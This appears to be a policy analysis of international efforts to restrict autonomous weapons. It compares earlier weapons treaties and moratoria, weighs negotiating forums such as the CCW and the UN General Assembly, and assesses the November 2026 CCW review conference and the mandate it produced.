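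A pause that covered only software would give other countries almost no warning when a state left it. Finland destroyed its mines, so it will need about two years after leaving the landmine treaty to begin making new ones, and its neighbours can watch it do so. A state that left a pause on autonomous weapons might need only to install software on drones it already owned. The lack of warning is a good argument for Heyns's longer list of activities, which included testing and production, although those are also difficult to check.

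Both treaties have survived the withdrawals. The landmine treaty still has 162 members, among them Norway, which borders Russia. Human Rights Watch (2026) counts 112 parties to the cluster munitions treaty, which Vanuatu joined in September 2025. Most of these countries do not expect an invasion, but the states now most interested in autonomous weapons often do.

### Do treaties change the conduct of countries outside them?

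Supporters of a treaty say stigma influences even powers that refuse to sign. The best evidence comes from landmines. Global Rift writes that for years even major countries outside the mine ban treaty largely avoided using anti-personnel mines, and Human Rights Watch (2024) credits that treaty with a fall in production and a "virtual end" to transfers.

Some of this restraint began before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. The United States last used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in the 1991 Gulf War, and Congress imposed a moratorium on exporting them in 1992, five years before other governments signed the treaty. The export moratorium is one of the more encouraging precedents for a pause, because other governments copied it and the campaign for a treaty grew alongside it, although the United States never joined the treaty.

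American limits on anti-personnel mines have also changed with the president. Barack Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump removed the restriction in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In November 2024 Biden's government decided to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that campaigners protested at a conference of the treaty's members. The United States has not joined the treaty, however, so it was free to make this decision. Russia, also outside the treaty, has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

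The record on cluster munitions is even weaker. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and none of these countries belongs to the treaty. The United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making the weapons, but it has since signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States, according to The National (2026). Wan and colleagues argue that the treaty has imposed "real reputational costs" on users. It may have, but these evidently did not deter Russia, Ukraine and the others.

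A treaty can also be very slow to influence countries that stay outside it. France and China refused to sign the 1963 nuclear test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. By the time they stopped, both could test underground instead. A moratorium of a few years would end before influence this slow took effect.

Opponents argue that only states that don't need restraining would join a treaty. Anderson and Waxman's prediction about who would join a moratorium is one version of this argument. If it were right, members of earlier weapons bans would have given up nothing of value. In fact, 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million mines under the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Landmine Monitor figures quoted by Global Rift. Human Rights Watch has found no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any state party since governments adopted the Convention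 on Cluster Munitions in 2008.

The withdrawals are further evidence against the opponents' claim. Five governments accepted sharp criticism from their allies to regain the right to lay mines, which they would not have done unless the treaty had been stopping them. It had bound them for years before they decided that the disadvantages were too great. Opponents can fairly say, however, that the treaties stopped restraining some members when the danger became acute, which is when the restraint mattered most.

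For autonomous weapons, both claims are too strong. A pause without the United States and Russia would probably restrain its own members, including some that make drones, until one of them felt seriously threatened. It would be unlikely to change how Russia fights in Ukraine. It might have more effect on the arms trade, because landmine campaigners had their clearest success among countries outside the treaty in limiting transfers, and customs officers can check shipments. But a company could deliver ordinary camera drones and send the customer autonomous targeting software a month later, so the pause would have to cover software updates as well as drones.

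## Should the rules be made in Geneva by consensus or elsewhere by majority?

A treaty without Russia and the United States would mainly restrain its own members, so supporters have a reason to negotiate where both countries take part. Both belong to the CCW, where either can block an agreement. Supporters could instead ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, or hold a separate conference for governments that already want a treaty, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions.

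A treaty made in any of these forums would bind only the states that join it. The choice of forum mainly determines who helps write the rules and who can block them.

### A protocol in Geneva

The best argument for the CCW is that its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel as well as most of the treaty's keenest supporters. Soldiers and military lawyers attend the talks, and armies are more likely to follow rules their own experts helped write. Most governments still preferred Geneva in 2025, including many that want a treaty. The humanitarian side agreed, and in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) the ICRC urged states to use the November conference to start negotiating a protocol.

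Japan supports the CCW for national security reasons. In 2024 it told the UN that every country with advanced technology should take part, and that it wanted effective rules, which need not be legally binding. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a news report from 日本時事新聞, adds that a protocol without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. This concern is fair, although North Korea does not belong to the CCW either.

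Consensus does not guarantee that the military powers will accept the result. The CCW adopted its blinding-laser protocol by consensus in 1995, but only 111 of its 128 parties had joined the protocol by May 2026. The United States and Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass and then stay out of it. By blocking one, they stop other governments from using the CCW to bind themselves. They probably fear that critics would judge every army by a protocol adopted by consensus.

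The veto can also help a treaty's supporters. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it because it was much weaker than the 2008 cluster munitions treaty. Supporters of strict rules on autonomous weapons could block a weak protocol in the same way.

The CCW has a poor record of producing new rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. That is true only if one excludes the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which mostly covers clearing up after the fighting. Even routine business can be difficult. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report vol 13 no 5*, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Its president had accepted the job on the understanding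 that the meeting would be short, and delegates skipped the general debate.

### A vote in New York

The General Assembly includes the states outside the CCW, and it could write rules for police as well as armies. In December 2016, 113 states voted there to open negotiations on banning nuclear weapons, and they had a treaty by the following July. The nuclear powers did not take part, which is the main argument against this route.

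The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, is a more encouraging precedent. Governments negotiated it at UN conferences that required consensus, so Iran, North Korea and Syria were able to block the final text in March 2013. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia also abstained and has not joined. The United States voted in favour but never ratified the treaty.

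At the Geneva disarmament conference in 1996, India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the General Assembly adopted it anyway. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also take a text drafted in Geneva to the General Assembly, but would have to be careful about the conditions for its entry into force. The test ban treaty is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including India.

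Tegmark seems to favour this route, but the Assembly's members have been more cautious. Their 2024 resolution mandated the New York consultations that 96 states attended in May 2025. The next resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" and asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The campaign called it extremely disappointing that the text did not reflect most states' wish to negotiate. Austria and 30 co-sponsors had proposed the resolution, so even the governments leading the effort in New York were not yet trying to move the negotiations there.

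### A conference of willing states

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties both followed failures in the CCW. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately, and 122 signed the resulting treaty 14 months later. In November 2006 a CCW review conference declined to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway started talks that produced a ban 18 months later.

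These conferences were quick partly because most participants had accepted the aim beforehand. Governments that opposed a treaty could stay away but could not veto the text. At a conference on autonomous weapons, supporters could restore the ban the GGE left out, on weapons that target people. They would need a government willing to organise and help pay for the talks, as Canada and Norway did.

Stop Killer Robots supports a treaty among willing states without ruling out the other options. In 2025 it asked states to start negotiating immediately "with all those who are willing to do so". Such a treaty would have the strongest written rules, but the recent withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munitions treaties suggest that it would probably have the least effect on the countries at greatest risk of war.

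### Twelve years of talks and four votes

CCW governments held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. They then created the GGE, which agreed on its 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate elements of an instrument, and it finished them in September 2026.

The General Assembly has moved faster because it votes. Each autumn its disarmament committee, in which every UN member has a seat, votes on a draft resolution. The full Assembly then votes on it, usually in December.

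| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| Plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The resolution received 166 votes in favour in the 2024 plenary, where 184 states voted, and 156 in the 2025 committee, where 169 voted. Because turnout differed, the drop does not show that support declined by ten states. Between the two committee votes, support rose by seven.

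The opposition has changed more. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in 2024. In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them, while China abstained. India had voted against in 2023 but no longer did.

The United States supported the resolutions under President Biden and opposed them under President Trump. Their requests have also become more demanding, from a report by the Secretary-General in 2023 to a call in 2026 for the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. But the 2025 text was mild, so the change of president probably explains more of the American reversal than the change of wording does.

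Some of the 163 states that voted in favour in October 2026 might not negotiate without the United States. Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that about 130 states support a binding instrument, but only 50 signed a call on 22 October for the November conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate. The 50 included France, Germany and Italy but not Britain. They asked for negotiations inside the CCW, and few have said whether they would join talks that the United States boycotted.

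### The review conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 November, with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. They had to decide what the GGE should do next and had several proposals to consider.

| Mandate | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
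| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **Adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest timetable. In a paper dated 13 November, they argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than repeat the same discussions beforehand. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also asked for a legally binding instrument as a matter of urgency.

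Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador, made the intermediate proposal. He was due to chair the committee handling the mandate and wrote the proposal in that role, as an attempt at compromise and not simply as Peru's position. Løvold reports that Schialer released it on 23 October, before closed consultations with other delegations. It kept the aim of a binding protocol but gave states a year longer than the seven wanted.

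In its paper of 4 November, the United States again argued for non-binding norms, adding that governments could apply them without waiting for ratification. Its proposed mandate would have run for five years, with a report to the next review conference in 2031. Non-binding norms are easier to update than a treaty, but they are also easier to drop for a state that wants to evade them.

As the conference opened, Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged states to agree on binding rules "before it is too late". Türk wanted much the same two bans as the ICRC. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though Jurist describes them as supporting one or open to negotiating one. These states made up about three-quarters of the CCW's membership, but under the consensus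 rule they could not outvote Russia or the United States.

Russia raised procedural objections during the week. Talks on a treaty mandate collapsed just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's resistance. According to the final document, the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and dropped the preamble of their final declaration. The document does not name the countries responsible, so it would be wrong to blame Russia for all these failures.

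Press accounts also differ on who weakened the outcome. The summary above the Associated Press report in Arab News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), singles out Russia, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States did not need to be the most obstructive delegation, because the outcome contains no commitment to a treaty and includes the ten meeting days a year that the country wanted.

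### What the new mandate allows

The conference endorsed the elements that the GGE had agreed in September and asked the group to turn them into an instrument by consensus, though the decision does not use the word "negotiate". The GGE is to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, what measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must also recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

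In 2027 the GGE will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September. Its chair will brief the annual meeting of the parties on 10–12 November, and the group will deliver its report to the 2028 meeting. The parties also agreed to hire one more full-time official for the convention.

This is some progress, because the GGE's mandate is now to write the instrument itself rather than only elements of one. But the group has just 20 days of formal meetings to write it, and it needed 30 to agree on the elements. The seven states wanted 25 days in a single year, and Schialer's draft would have provided 30 over two years.

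A state that opposes a treaty will have several more chances to block one. It can reject the GGE's text, refuse to let the group recommend a binding text, or refuse to adopt a protocol when the parties meet in 2028. Supporters can also block a recommendation for a non-binding text, but the talks may then produce no agreement, which would suit opponents better than supporters.

Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the decision a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators insisted that the decision was better than nothing and that it proved UN disarmament talks could still function. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and called the conference a missed opportunity, although it thought the large majority in favour of negotiations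 had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots said the diluted mandate would delay a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

The Swiss are right that the mandate improves on the last one, but states should not rely on it alone. The most sensible course would be to use the GGE until 2028 while preparing to take its text to the General Assembly, as governments did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters would still get American and Russian technical advice without giving either country a veto. They would need to begin soon, since they do not yet know how many of the 98 states would join them in the General Assembly. If too few would, a smaller conference could still produce a treaty, though it would have less influence on the arms trade.

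### What a General Assembly resolution could do for a moratorium

A majority in the General Assembly could call on all states to declare national moratoria, much as Heyns asked the Human Rights Council to do in 2013. The resolution could list the activities to be suspended and call for the pause to last until a set date or until a treaty takes effect. It could also request that the Secretary-General publish a register of national declarations. States could adopt the resolution within a year, and neither Russia nor the United States could veto it.

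The resolution would have political force but would not legally bind even the governments that voted for it. Resolutions can sometimes help show that a rule has become customary law, which binds states without a treaty. But the International Court of Justice found in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Assembly's resolutions against them did not establish such a rule, partly because many states had voted against or abstained. A moratorium opposed by several leading military powers would face a similar problem.

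Earlier calls for moratoria have had very different results:

- **Driftnet fishing.** In 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide moratorium on fishing the high seas with very large drifting nets, to take effect by the end of 1992. The main fishing fleets largely complied, helped by an American threat to restrict imports from countries that did not.
- **Executions.** Since 2007 the Assembly has repeatedly called for a moratorium on the death penalty. China, Iran and the United States have continued to execute people.
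- **Anti-satellite missiles.** In 2022 the Assembly asked states to promise not to destroy satellites in missile tests, a promise the United States had already made. More than 30 other countries have followed, but Russia and China voted against the resolution and have not made the promise.

The driftnet moratorium succeeded because a powerful country, the United States, was willing to enforce it. The United States opposes a moratorium on autonomous weapons, so a broad resolution would probably gather promises mainly from countries that have few such weapons.

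A moratorium on exports would be easier to obtain. In 1993, four years before the landmine treaty, the General Assembly called without a vote for a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel landmines that endanger civilians. A similar resolution could ask states not to transfer anti-personnel autonomous weapons, or the software that turns an ordinary drone into one. Countries at war could keep the weapons they already have. The United States might still object, but it has often said it does not want these weapons to reach terrorists, so it would find a vote against such a resolution harder to explain.
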